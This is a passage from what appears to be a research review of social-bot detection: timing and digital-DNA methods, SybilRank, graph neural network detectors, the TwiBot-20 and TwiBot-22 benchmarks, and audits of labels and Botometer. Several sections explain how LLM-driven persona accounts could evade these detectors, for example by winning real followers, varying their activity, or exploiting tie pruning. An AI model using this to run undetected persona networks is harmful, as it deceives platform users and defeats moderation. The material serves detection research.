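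Other methods compare the timing of activity across accounts. DeBot, from the University of New Mexico, looks for accounts whose bursts of activity match, even if one lags slightly behind the other. Two unrelated users will sometimes post in the same second, but not dozens of times in a row. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* quotes the developers as reporting thousands of bots a day with this method. SynchroTrap groups accounts that repeatedly take the same action within the same time window.

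### Cresci-2017: bots built to look human

The test that most weakened confidence in single-account detectors came from the same Italian group, in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017). Its dataset, now known as Cresci-2017, contains three families of "social spambots": 991 accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014, 3,457 that advertised a phone app, and 464 that advertised products on Amazon. For comparison, it also includes simpler spambots, fake followers that the researchers had bought in 2013, and the accounts of 3,474 people who had answered a question sent to them on Twitter.

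The Rome accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers, many of them real. They posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and videos. All of them retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. Some people tried to talk to the accounts but never got an answer.

The researchers paid 247 Twitter users from 42 countries to classify accounts. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided. The crowd caught 91 percent of the traditional spambots but only 24 percent of the social ones, and wrongly flagged 8 percent of humans. The 91 percent is inflated because participants had to pass a screening test that included traditional spambots. The 24 and 8 percent are almost the same as the 23 and 9 percent reconstructed for the Notre Dame students, who judged bots run by GPT-4 and other models of that period. The tasks were quite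 different, so the match is partly luck, but people evidently missed most human-looking bots well before language models wrote the posts.

The next table shows the shares of bots and humans that several methods flagged when tested on two of the families. "Yang" is a 2013 classifier designed to catch spammers who adapt to detection. This Yang is not the co-author of the fox8 study.

| Method | Rome bots | Humans | Amazon bots | Humans |
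|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd | 8% | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| Yang | 17% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

People flagged the Rome bots exactly as often as they flagged real people. BotOrNot did only slightly better on those bots, but it caught nearly all of the Amazon spammers, more than digital DNA did. Bots built to look human therefore vary in how hard they are to detect, and a detector's result on one botnet is a poor guide to its result on another.

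The published F1 scores give a less favourable picture of BotOrNot: 0.288 and 0.761, against 0.977 and 0.923 for digital DNA. They aren't comparable. BotOrNot's figures only fit together if bots made up about 26 percent of its first test and 13 percent of its second, while digital DNA had equal numbers of bots and humans. With equal numbers, BotOrNot would have scored about 0.93 on the Amazon spammers, level with digital DNA. (The paper also prints a false-positive rate of about 2 percent for BotOrNot in that test, which contradicts its other figures. They fit the 8 percent in the table.)

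Digital DNA's lead on the Rome bots is large under any measure, but the test favoured the method because the researchers had identified the social spambots in a similar way, by comparing accounts with one another and looking for similar behaviour. Both the labelling and the detector may have missed any bot in the original sample that behaved unlike the rest. In a further test, Cresci and colleagues mixed the bots into groups of 5,000 accounts at rates between 1 and 10 percent, and the method performed worse when bots were rarer.

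### What each signal assumes

All of these detectors depend on assumptions about what bots are like. The last column of this table covers the simplest use of a language model, in which a conventional program runs the account and the model only writes the text.

| Signal | Assumption | Does a model that only writes text change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Bots are new | No |
| Followers | Bots are poorly followed | Not directly, but better posts may attract followers |
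| Posting rate | Bots are fast | No |
| Order of actions | Bots are repetitive | Only if the account starts replying more |
| Posting times | Bots are regular or synchronised | No |
| Wording | Bots reuse templates | Yes |

The first three assumptions held on average in Katyal's older Twitter data. Bots followed about 15 accounts for every follower, compared with 1.5 for humans, and posted 26 times a day, compared with 5. But a few extremely busy accounts raised the bots' average, so posting rate separated bots from humans much less well than the averages suggest. Katyal expects operators who patiently build up an account before using it to defeat age-based features altogether.

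Operators could already break these assumptions without a language model. The Rome bots had many followers and posted at a modest rate, and most of the fox8 accounts were old. Botometer failed to separate the fox8 accounts from human accounts.

A language model changes a bot's wording more than any other signal. Botometer's language and sentiment features relied on bots repeating themselves or writing in a narrow register, but a model can vary its phrasing and register on request. Features based on account history don't depend on wording, and rewriting the bots' text didn't affect them in Katyal's tests.

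### When the model also chooses the actions

If a program is set to post at 9:00 and uses a language model to write the text, the post appears at 9:00 and adds an A to the digital DNA string, just as a stock phrase would. A botnet with fluent, varied text can therefore still have a very repetitive activity history.

A language model can change an account's string indirectly, by making replies practical. A bot with stock phrases has little reason to reply to people, since it would soon give itself away, and the Rome bots never did. An account that replies to people has more Cs in its string, and their timing depends on when others write to it. Both changes make the account look more like a person's.

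The change is greater if the model also selects the actions. If the program prompts the model every few minutes for the persona's next action, the answer depends on the account's feed. Two personas with different interests and contacts would get different actions, so their strings would share shorter stretches, and neither string would necessarily compress well. The model could also make the account busy during a football match and silent overnight.

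Defeating simple tests of repetition and regularity does not require a language model. A random number generator that picks actions in human proportions and spaces them with human-like gaps would also do it. A language model adds a connection between the timing and the content, so that the account is active when its supposed owner would have something to say.

A model that chooses actions might also introduce regularities of its own. It might answer every mention, which few people do, or act only when the program calls it. A hundred personas on the same model with similar instructions might react alike to the same news. TRACE-Bot depends on the behaviour of LLM-driven bots having some such regularity. The older benchmarks can't show whether it does, because none of their bots used a model to choose actions.

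## Benchmark tests of graph-based detectors

An operator controls what an account posts and when, but has less control over who connects with it, because other people decide whether to follow it or accept its friend request. Graph-based detectors use those decisions. They treat a social network as a graph, with accounts as points and ties such as friendships or follows as lines between them.

### Spreading trust through friendships

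In 2011 Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, employed 14 people full-time to find and delete fake accounts. They worked from user reports, and only about 5 percent of the accounts they inspected were fake. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced SybilRank, which gave Tuenti's staff a better list by ranking accounts using friendships alone.

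SybilRank assumes that fake accounts gain few friendships with real people, however many they form with each other. Staff first check some accounts by hand, and the program divides a fixed amount of "trust" among those that pass. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and collects the shares they send. The new trust of an account *v* is

T′(v) = sum of T(u) / deg(u) over all friends u of v

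where T(u) is the trust that friend *u* held before the round and deg(u) is the number of friends *u* has.

Trust spreads slowly to the fake accounts because it can reach them only through their few ties to real users. SybilRank stops before the trust has spread evenly, after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts do not rank high just for being popular, and treats the lowest-ranked accounts as suspects.

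Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real users and four fakes, with a single friendship linking the two groups. They divide 648 units of trust between two of the real users. After four rounds, every real user has at least 30 units per friend and no fake has more than 18. After more than fifty rounds, every account has 27 units per friend, so the ranking no longer separates real users from fakes.

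They also proved that if fakes make *g* friendships with randomly chosen real users in a well-connected network of *n* accounts, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows no faster than *g* log *n*. Creating more fakes therefore doesn't help an operator much, but befriending more real people does. In a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook users and 5,000 fakes, the AUC fell to about 0.7 once the fakes had 1,500 friendships with real users.

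SybilRank ranked about 11 million accounts at Tuenti. Staff inspected samples from the bottom of the list and found that nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share dropped abruptly to about half and then to a tenth. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users. These figures measure precision, but SybilRank's recall is unknown because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential.

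Many real people do befriend strangers. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) cites an experiment on Facebook in which more than 20 percent of users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and more than 60 percent accepted requests from accounts with at least one contact in common. The assumption is weaker still on Twitter, where connecting with strangers is one of the main features, according to *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion* (2017). SybilRank also requires ties that both sides have accepted, but a follow on Twitter or Mastodon goes in one direction and often needs no permission.

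Later methods tried to use how fakes gain friends. Boshmaf (2016) tested Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their ties less weight. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. A tenfold gain is possible only where SybilRank's precision was 10 percent or less, so it can't apply to the part of the list where SybilRank had done well in 2011. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which looks at who receives a new Facebook account's friend requests and how they respond. Its AUC was above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests. A charming persona might get more acceptances than the fakes in that test did.

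### How message passing works

SybilRank uses only an account's friend connections. A graph neural network also uses the account's profile and posts, and it learns from labelled accounts how much weight to give each kind of information.

The network represents every account as a list of numbers, called a vector. It then repeats a step called message passing, which combines each account's vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *BotMoE*, give the general form, which amounts to

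new vector of i = UPDATE(old vector of i, AGGREGATE(old vectors of i's neighbours))

The designer chooses the two functions. AGGREGATE is often an average. After one round, an account's vector contains information about its neighbours, and after two rounds it also contains information about those neighbours' own neighbours.

BotRGCN is a well-known example from Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*. An account's starting vector comes from four sources: its profile description, its tweets, numbers such as followers and days active, and yes-or-no settings such as whether it still has the default profile picture. A language model called RoBERTa turns the description and tweets into numbers. The update for account *i* is

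xᵢ′ = Θ_self · xᵢ + Θ_following · (mean of xⱼ over the accounts that i follows) + Θ_follower · (mean of xⱼ over the accounts that follow i)

Here x is an account's vector, and each Θ is a table of weights that the program adjusts during training. A final layer turns the finished vector into a bot score.

Separate weights for the two kinds of tie let BotRGCN learn to treat following many bots as more suspicious than being followed by them. This is useful because an account chooses whom it follows, but anyone can acquire bot followers. BotRGCN worked best with two rounds of message passing.

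### What neighbours do to a persona's score

A simplified version shows what message passing can do for a persona account. Suppose each account's vector is a single number, its bot score. There is only one round, in which each account's new score is half its own score plus half the average of its neighbours' scores, with all ties counted equally.

| Account and its own score | Neighbours | Neighbours' average | New score |
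|---|---|---|---|
| Lone persona, 0.2 | 9 humans at 0.1, 1 bot at 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Persona among obvious bots, 0.2 | 13 bots at 0.9, 3 humans at 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Persona among other personas, 0.2 | 13 bots at 0.2, 3 humans at 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Person with many bot followers, 0.1 | 13 bots at 0.9, 3 humans at 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The lone persona looks human and mixes with humans, so its score hardly changes. The score of the persona among obvious bots more than doubles, which might be enough to flag it if the cut-off is low. But when its 13 bot neighbours also look human, their scores are too low to raise its own. The fox8 accounts were probably close to this last case, because they followed one another but Botometer scored them as human.

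The real person in the last row comes out almost as suspicious as the persona in the second row. BotRGCN's separate weights could reduce that error if the person doesn't follow the bots back.

So a graph model can detect the persona only if some accounts near it are visibly automated, or if the ties themselves form a pattern the model has learned. Real models can learn such patterns because they average whole vectors rather than scores. For instance, a model might learn that an account is probably a bot if its neighbours all have similar ages and follower counts, even if each neighbour looks human. To learn that, it needs labelled examples of bot networks built in a similar way.

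### What later models add

RGT, the model in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), learns how much weight to give each neighbour and each kind of tie, whereas plain averaging weights all neighbours equally. RGT worked better with both follower and following ties than with only one of them.

BotMoE (2023) analyses an account's profile, text and ties separately. For each, it has two or three small networks, called experts, and assigns the account to those that suit its community, so different experts can assess a sports fan and a political commentator. It also measures whether the three kinds of information are consistent with each other. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a bot's recent retweets looked normal, but most of its neighbours were bots and it had posted an excessive number of tweets. The model gave the bot's ties and profile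 more weight than its text.

Other recent models address ties between unlike accounts. When a bot follows many people, averaging makes its vector more like theirs. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, HOFA (2023) was designed for bots that disguise themselves by connecting to real users. It adds ties between accounts that resemble each other, and its attention mechanism can use differences between neighbours as well as similarities. BECE (2024) estimates how reliable each tie is and filters out the doubtful ones. According to the summary in *TRACE-Bot*, BotBR (2025) uses attention to balance an account's behaviour against its other features and has a component for detecting unreliable ties. *BotCF* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2025) adds features of the community an account belongs to.

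*RABot* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes some ties outright. It predicts a label for the account at each end of a tie, subtracts the difference between the two predictions from 1, and cuts the tie if the result is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and changes during training. RABot also creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending the vectors of similar accounts.

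In the simplified example, pruning can help a persona escape detection. With a threshold of 0.5, the program cuts the tie between a persona at 0.2 and an obvious bot at 0.9, because their similarity is only 0.3. The persona among 13 obvious bots then keeps only its three human neighbours, and its score falls to 0.15 instead of rising to 0.48. Pruning also lowers the score of the real person with 13 bot followers, from 0.43 to 0.10, because both accounts look human on their own features. RABot learns its predictions from labelled ties, so it might avoid wrongly cutting the ties of personas like the ones it trained on, but it is more likely to cut those of a new kind.

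### TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22

Graph-based detectors need datasets that include connections between accounts, which most older bot datasets left out. The two standard benchmarks, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, both predate ChatGPT. Graph models' results have been much less consistent on LLM-driven bots than on these benchmarks.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) collected the *TwiBot-20* dataset in the summer of 2020. They started from 40 prominent accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, along with other users active in those areas, and followed ties outward for up to three steps. The dataset has 229,573 accounts and 33 million tweets, but only 11,826 accounts are labeled, 56 percent of them as bots. Detectors can use the profiles and posts of the unlabeled accounts as context.

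Five paid annotators examined each labelled account in TwiBot-20. The researchers counted accounts with Twitter's verified badge as human, and accepted the annotators' verdict on other accounts if four of the five agreed. They sent questions by direct message to many of the remaining account owners and settled the other cases themselves. BotRGCN's inputs include the verified badge, so part of its task on TwiBot-20 is to recover the rule that verified accounts are labelled human.

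The graph in TwiBot-20 is sparse. The dataset's paper reports 455,958 follow relationships, exactly twice the 227,979 that BotRGCN uses, presumably because the paper counts each tie from both ends. That leaves about one tie per account. Twitter users typically have many more, so the benchmark tests how well a model can detect bots from a small sample of each account's neighbourhood.

The TwiBot-22 dataset (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) has a million labelled accounts, 14 percent of them bots. It includes 88 million tweets and 170 million ties of 14 types, such as follows, likes, mentions and retweets. The sampling started from the account of NeurIPS, an AI research conference, and was designed to include varied accounts as it moved outward.

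The dataset's million accounts were too many to label by hand, so experts labelled 1,000, and the researchers used 800 of these to train seven classifiers. They then trained a final model on the classifiers' predictions combined with eight hand-written rules, and used it to label the dataset. Its labels matched the experts' for 90.5 percent of the 200 accounts held back from training.

Three of the seven classifiers were graph neural networks, and one of those was the same type as BotRGCN. A graph detector may therefore score well on TwiBot-22 partly by reproducing the errors of similar models. That makes TwiBot-22 weaker evidence than TwiBot-20 that graphs improve detection, although label noise affects both datasets.

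### Scores on the two benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained and tested several detectors on both datasets. SGBot is a set of decision trees that uses only profile information, and RoBERTa on its own uses only text.

| Detector | Information used | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 F1 | TwiBot-22 accuracy | TwiBot-22 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer | Profile, text, ties, timing | 53.1% | 0.53 | 49.9% | 0.43 |
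| RoBERTa | Text | 75.5% | 0.73 | 72.1% | 0.21 |
| SGBot | Profile | 81.6% | 0.85 | 75.1% | 0.37 |
| BotRGCN | Profile, text, ties | 85.7% | 0.87 | 78.9% | 0.55 |
| RGT | Profile, text, ties | 86.6% | 0.88 | 76.5% | 0.43 |
| BotMoE | Profile, text, ties | 87.8% | 0.89 | 79.3% | 0.57 |

Botometer scores low partly because it was trained on other datasets, while the rest were trained on each benchmark. BotMoE has the best score in every column, but its lead on TwiBot-22 is doubtful. Feng and colleagues got an accuracy of 79.7 percent and an F1 of 0.575 with BotRGCN on that dataset, both slightly better than BotMoE's results.

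A detector can score high on TwiBot-20 and still flag many humans as bots. If the test accounts have the same 56 percent share of bots as the labelled data, BotMoE's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught about 91 percent of bots and wrongly flagged about 16 percent of humans. That false-positive rate would be unworkable on a platform where most accounts belong to people.

Some detectors that caught few bots on TwiBot-22, with an F1 between 0.1 and 0.2, still reached 71 or 72 percent accuracy. This suggests that about 70 percent of the test accounts were human, compared with 86 percent in the whole dataset, so a detector that flagged no accounts would be about 70 percent accurate. BotRGCN did better, but on the same assumption it caught only about 46 percent of bots, even though it had trained on accounts from the same dataset, and it wrongly flagged 6 percent of humans.

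### How much the graph adds

Feng and colleagues compared 35 detectors on two benchmarks, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, and graph-based models took the top five places on both. The top five beat the average of all the detectors by 13.8 percent on TwiBot-20 and 8.2 percent on TwiBot-22, but this overstates the advantage of using a graph because the average includes some very weak methods. The best detector with a graph beat the best without one by about three points on each benchmark, scoring 86.9 percent against 84.0 percent on TwiBot-20 and 79.7 percent against 76.5 percent on TwiBot-22.

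A more direct test is to remove the graph component from a model and leave the rest. Feng and colleagues did this for six detectors, including these three:

| Detector | TwiBot-20, with graph | Without | TwiBot-22, with graph | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 85.7% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| RGT | 86.6% | 82.6% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| EvolveBot | 65.8% | 65.1% | 71.1% | 71.0% |

BotRGCN and RGT made about a fifth fewer errors on TwiBot-20 with the graph than without it. EvolveBot, an older method that uses hand-designed network features, gained almost nothing. On TwiBot-22, the graph raised BotRGCN's F1 from 0.41 to 0.58 but RGT's only from 0.41 to 0.43, so the benefit depends heavily on the model even on the same data.

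Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in BotMoE. Without its graph component, the model's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell from 87.8 to 80.6 percent, compared with 87.0 percent without its text component and 87.1 percent without its profile component. The larger drop may not come from the loss of ties alone, because the graph component also uses each account's profile and text as input. Removing it therefore takes away a second copy of that information, whereas removing the text component leaves the text in the graph. The version without the graph also scored lower than SGBot, which uses only profiles, so its score is a poor measure of how well a detector can do without ties.

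A badly designed graph model can score lower than a model that uses no graph. A plain graph convolutional network, which averages an account's own vector with its neighbours', scored 77.5 percent on TwiBot-20, about five points below BotRGCN without any graph. On TwiBot-22 the same kind of network scored 78.4 percent, better than every detector without a graph. The difference may come from the labelling, TwiBot-22's richer set of ties, or both.

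Ties between accounts also helped some models with unfamiliar communities. Feng and colleagues divided part of TwiBot-22 into ten communities, trained each detector on one and tested it on another. BotRGCN had the best average accuracy of the detectors tested. But GAT, another graph neural network, did 2.55 points worse than LOBO, a detector without a graph, although GAT had beaten LOBO on both full benchmarks. The communities came from one dataset with one labelling method, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from old bots to LLM-driven personas.

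Liu and colleagues also took models trained on the original data and tested them after adding human-bot ties to the test set, up to double the original number. In separate tests, they gave the bots text or profile details copied from humans. BotMoE and RGT declined least, but BotMoE still lost 23.9 percent under the heaviest manipulation of ties and profiles, compared with 9.9 percent for text. A persona that wins real followers through conversation would create such ties without forging them.

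### Results since 2024

Newer models have raised the TwiBot-20 scores only slightly. The results below come from Zhang and colleagues. Their comparison does not include BotMoE, so that row comes from Liu and colleagues.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BotMoE (2023) | 87.8% | 0.892 |
| LMBot (2024) | 86.6% | 0.873 |
| BotDGT (2024) | 87.1% | 0.878 |
| BECE (2024) | 87.2% | 0.880 |
| SEBot (2024) | 87.3% | 0.881 |
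| RABot (2026), built on RGT | 87.9% | 0.884 |

RABot has the highest accuracy, by a tenth of a point, but a lower F1 than BotMoE. Its pruning and artificial examples helped weak models most, adding 4.5 points to the plain graph convolutional network but only 1.4 to RGT. *Social bot detection framework fusing multi-scale wavelet enhancement and self-supervised learning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its detector, W2A-BotNet, beat the next-best method tested by 2.21 points. It uses an account's text, profile and ties, along with regular cycles and sudden bursts in the account's behaviour.

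Most of these differences are too small to rank the models. The TwiBot-20 test set has about 1,180 accounts, a tenth of those labelled, so one percentage point is about 12 accounts. At 87 percent accuracy, the margin of error from the choice of test accounts is about two points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models classify the same accounts, but a lead of a few tenths of a point means little. Zhang and colleagues report much narrower error ranges because theirs reflect only the variation between five training runs of each model.

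Graph detectors are also harder to run than detectors that classify each account separately. With two rounds of message passing, scoring an account requires data on its neighbours and their neighbours. One method that scored 86.7 percent on TwiBot-20 ran out of memory on TwiBot-22. The administrator of a Mastodon instance may also lack the necessary data, because the server holds data on only part of the network's ties. LMBot may avoid both problems by transferring what a graph model has learned into a language model, which can then classify accounts without the graph. Its accuracy on TwiBot-20 is about the same as RGT's.

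## Audits of labels, datasets and false alarms

A detector can score well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with bots. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the bot and human accounts may differ incidentally because researchers collected them separately. Several teams have looked for these problems, and others have checked Botometer's scores for accounts whose owners they could identify.

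### Shortcuts in the standard datasets

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human accounts in Cresci-2017 had tweeted the word "earthquake", because they came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters. In that project, a program replied to people who mentioned an earthquake and asked for more information. Checking for that one word classifies 98 percent of the dataset correctly, only about two points below the best published neural network.

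A feature like this is a shortcut that separates bots from humans in one dataset because of how the data was collected, and it may be useless anywhere else. A detector that relied on this feature would label people who had never mentioned an earthquake as bots.

Hays and colleagues trained small decision trees on eleven datasets and compared the results with those of the best published detectors. Each tree classified accounts with at most four yes-or-no questions, using only the kinds of features those detectors had used.

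| Dataset | Most questions per account | Small tree's accuracy | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% |
| Gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% |

On TwiBot-20, the small tree checks only whether the account has a verified badge, which largely repeats the labelling rule. On Caverlee-2011, the creation date matters, probably because the researchers collected active spam accounts, few of which were more than a month old when collection began. RTbust-2019 looks like an exception because its makers identified bots by suspicious retweet timing, and the small tree had no timing data.

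The verified badge may be a shortcut in Katyal's data too, since nearly half of the humans had one but only 1 percent of the bots did. But it can't explain the whole result, because calling every unverified account a bot would be right about 69 percent of the time, while the profile-and-history classifier was right 92 percent of the time. Popularity may also have helped, since the humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day, compared with nine for the bots.

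If simple rules work because bots really are simple, a detector trained on some datasets should also work on others. Hays and colleagues tested this by training sets of decision trees on all but one dataset and testing them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so chance is 50 percent. The detectors scored between 52 and 57 percent on six of the ten datasets. They scored above 75 percent on three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

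In a related test, the trees were trained on one dataset at a time and used only four counts: followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. Adding the other features that each pair of datasets shared made little difference. A detector with Botometer's 1,200 features might still transfer better to other datasets.

Botometer's version 4 sorts bots by type, but a classifier trained on one seller's fake followers may still learn that seller's habits. A single question was enough to identify, with 97 percent accuracy, which of two collections a fake follower came from.

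### Leaving out one kind of bot

In *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) used a stricter test for unfamiliar bots. They assembled more than 1.5 million bot accounts in about 20 classes, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. They collected human accounts by starting from a real user and following friendships outward for up to four steps, assuming that people rarely follow bots. Their classifiers used 30 features from profiles and tweets, but no network data.

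When the training data included every class, the best classifier was 98 percent accurate. To stop the largest botnets from dominating, the researchers then limited each class to 500 accounts, and accuracy fell to 94 percent. Finally, they left out one class at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the omitted class. On average, it caught 58 percent of the bots in the omitted class.

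The results varied widely by class. The classifier caught 98 percent of the "bursty" bots, which tweeted a few links to blacklisted sites right after they were created and then went silent. It caught less than 3 percent of three families of spambots. It caught 0.7 percent of one of these families, which, judging by its size, was the phone-app advertisers from Cresci-2017. Guessing at random would have worked much better, so these bots must have resembled the human accounts more than they resembled the other bots.

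The drop from 94 to 58 percent is not quite a fair comparison, because the higher figure seems to cover humans as well as bots. A better one comes from a further test, in which Echeverría and colleagues put some of the missing bots back into the training data. Averaged over 13 classes, recall rose from 58 percent with no examples to 92 percent with 256. The speed of improvement differed between classes:

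| Kind of bot | No examples | 8 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-app advertisers | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Star Wars bots | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers | 64% | 67% | 74% | 95% |
| Bots caught with decoy accounts | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |

The two classes that improved fastest each came from a single botnet or campaign whose accounts closely resembled one another. The bots caught with decoy accounts were more mixed in with real users on the researchers' map of the data, and even 256 examples barely helped. If the same pattern holds for LLM-driven personas, a few dozen confirmed accounts might be enough to find the rest of one operator's network, but they would not necessarily help find another operator's.

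### Botometer on known humans and bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The humans were members of the German parliament and the US Congress. The bots were 27 German-language bots and 928 mostly self-declared bots from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots, and similar sources. They also included a hand-labelled dataset that Botometer's developers had used for training. They collected Botometer version 3 scores for 4,134 accounts daily for three months in 2019.

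Botometer separated American politicians from bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC was 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots. It was 0.86 on the training data from its developers and 0.85 overall.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots, an estimate of the rate on Twitter. They used a cut-off of 0.76, which other researchers had chosen for a study of the 2017 German election. At that setting, Botometer caught 20 percent of the bots, and 41 percent of the accounts it flagged were human. When the humans were all German politicians, it caught 10 percent of the bots, and 76 percent of the flagged accounts were human.

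Scores also changed as accounts posted new material. Over the three months, 27 percent of the Botwiki group had scores on both sides of the cut-off, as did 7.4 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the American ones. Two studies of the same accounts a few weeks apart could therefore produce different lists of bots. A platform that checked everyone daily and acted on any high score would also accuse more people than it would with a single check.

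Botometer's developers, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, replied in the paper that introduced version 4. They agreed that version 3 produced too many false positives and false negatives, and said this had motivated the redesign. But they argued that media teams often run politicians' accounts with scheduling software, so some of the supposed false positives might have been partly automated. They also noted that the test excluded suspended accounts, which could have made Botometer's precision and recall look worse than they were.

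Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined the 27 politicians who had scored above the cut-off. They found automation in one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the study. These findings largely answer the objection about scheduling software, but not the one about suspended accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that version 4 performed better overall, but thought the problems with drift and languages other than English remained.

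It is hard to tell how much better version 4 classified these accounts. After removing the Botwiki accounts from its training data, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.84 on a sample of American politicians and bots, and 0.80 on a sample of German politicians and the same bots. About two-thirds of each sample were bots, so flagging every account as a bot would have given an F1 of 0.78 on the first sample and 0.80 on the second.

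Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil made a harsher critique in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. In April 2018, Botometer gave 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5, the most common cut-off. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 percent, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the good result for American politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test is weak evidence of how well Botometer classifies other people's accounts.

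Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated the study of the German election. The original researchers had estimated that 9.9 percent of the German parties' followers were bots in 2017. With the same cut-off, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8 percent in 2019, or about 270,000 accounts. They inspected a sample of 109, along with flagged accounts from other studies. Among hundreds of accounts they found no social bots, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people.

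Their strict definition required automation, a pretence of being human and malicious intent. They also inspected accounts by eye, so they could have missed a convincing persona. This was a modest risk in 2019, when few bots could hold a conversation, but it would be a serious weakness in a similar audit today.

### When people can't recognise the bots

In *Experimental Evaluation*, Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues (2024) looked at how 41 papers on bot detection obtained their labels and found that most used datasets labelled by people. They describe a "ground-truth label problem", in which annotators who can't recognise a bot record it as human, and a detector trained on their labels learns the same mistake.

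To test how well people label bots, researchers bought "likes" on the Russian social network VKontakte from three companies and noted which accounts delivered them. They then asked 62 students to classify a mixture of these accounts and others. The students recognised 84 percent of the cheapest accounts and 79 percent of the mid-priced ones. They recognised only 41 percent of the expensive ones, which the sellers had stolen or bought from real users, and 56 percent of those in the top category, which belonged to people paid for each task.

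This is indirect evidence about LLM-driven personas. A person paid to like a post is not a bot in the sense used here, so "human" would often have been the right label for the top category. The stolen-account result is more relevant because it shows how an account's real history can mislead annotators. The Notre Dame experiment is more direct evidence because its bots were LLM-driven personas. Participants flagged about 23 percent of the bots and 9 percent of the humans, which Radivojevic and colleagues believe confirms the label problem.

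Suppose annotators with those error rates label 1,000 personas and 1,000 humans for a new benchmark:

| | Labelled bot | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | 230 | 770 |
| Humans | 90 | 910 |

A detector that reproduced these labels exactly would score 100 percent accuracy on the benchmark while missing 77 percent of the personas. A detector that identified every account correctly would match only 1,140 of the 2,000 labels and score 57 percent, so it would rank lower.

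A majority vote among annotators removes some random mistakes, but not the ones that most people make. In Cresci-2017, a majority vote caught only 24 percent of the social spambots. Some researchers drop accounts that annotators disagree on, which removes many of the hardest cases. *Social Bots* advises labelling accounts from the setting under study, but this works only if somebody there can recognise the bots.

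Researchers can get labels in other ways, each with its own bias:

| Source of labels | Bias |
|---|---|
| Bots that disclose themselves | They have no need to pass as human, so they may behave quite differently from bots that hide |
| Operators' mistakes, such as the refusals that the fox8 accounts posted | They expose only careless operators |
| Platform suspensions | They miss the bots that the platform missed, and include accounts suspended for other reasons |
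| Accounts bought from sellers | They represent the commercial market, and may include stolen accounts and paid people |
| Bots that researchers run | They reflect the researchers' design, which real operators may not share |

Of these methods, only having researchers run the bots makes a bot label certain. But a detector trained on such bots could learn a quirk of the researchers' software, such as how often it checks for replies. Training a detector on bots from one source and testing it on bots from another would be more convincing, because the two sets are less likely to share such a quirk.

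Researchers need to choose the human accounts as carefully as the bots. The "earthquake" shortcut came from how researchers chose the humans in Cresci-2017, not the bots. Collecting human accounts from before cheap language models would keep LLM-driven personas out of the human group, but detectors could then use the dates of an account's posts as a new shortcut.

### Rare bots and false accusations

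Even with perfect labels, a detector can do well on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags as bots on a real platform. A detector with 98.7 percent recall and 98.3 percent precision on a test with equal numbers of bots and humans flags 987 of every 1,000 bots and about 17 of every 1,000 humans, a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent.

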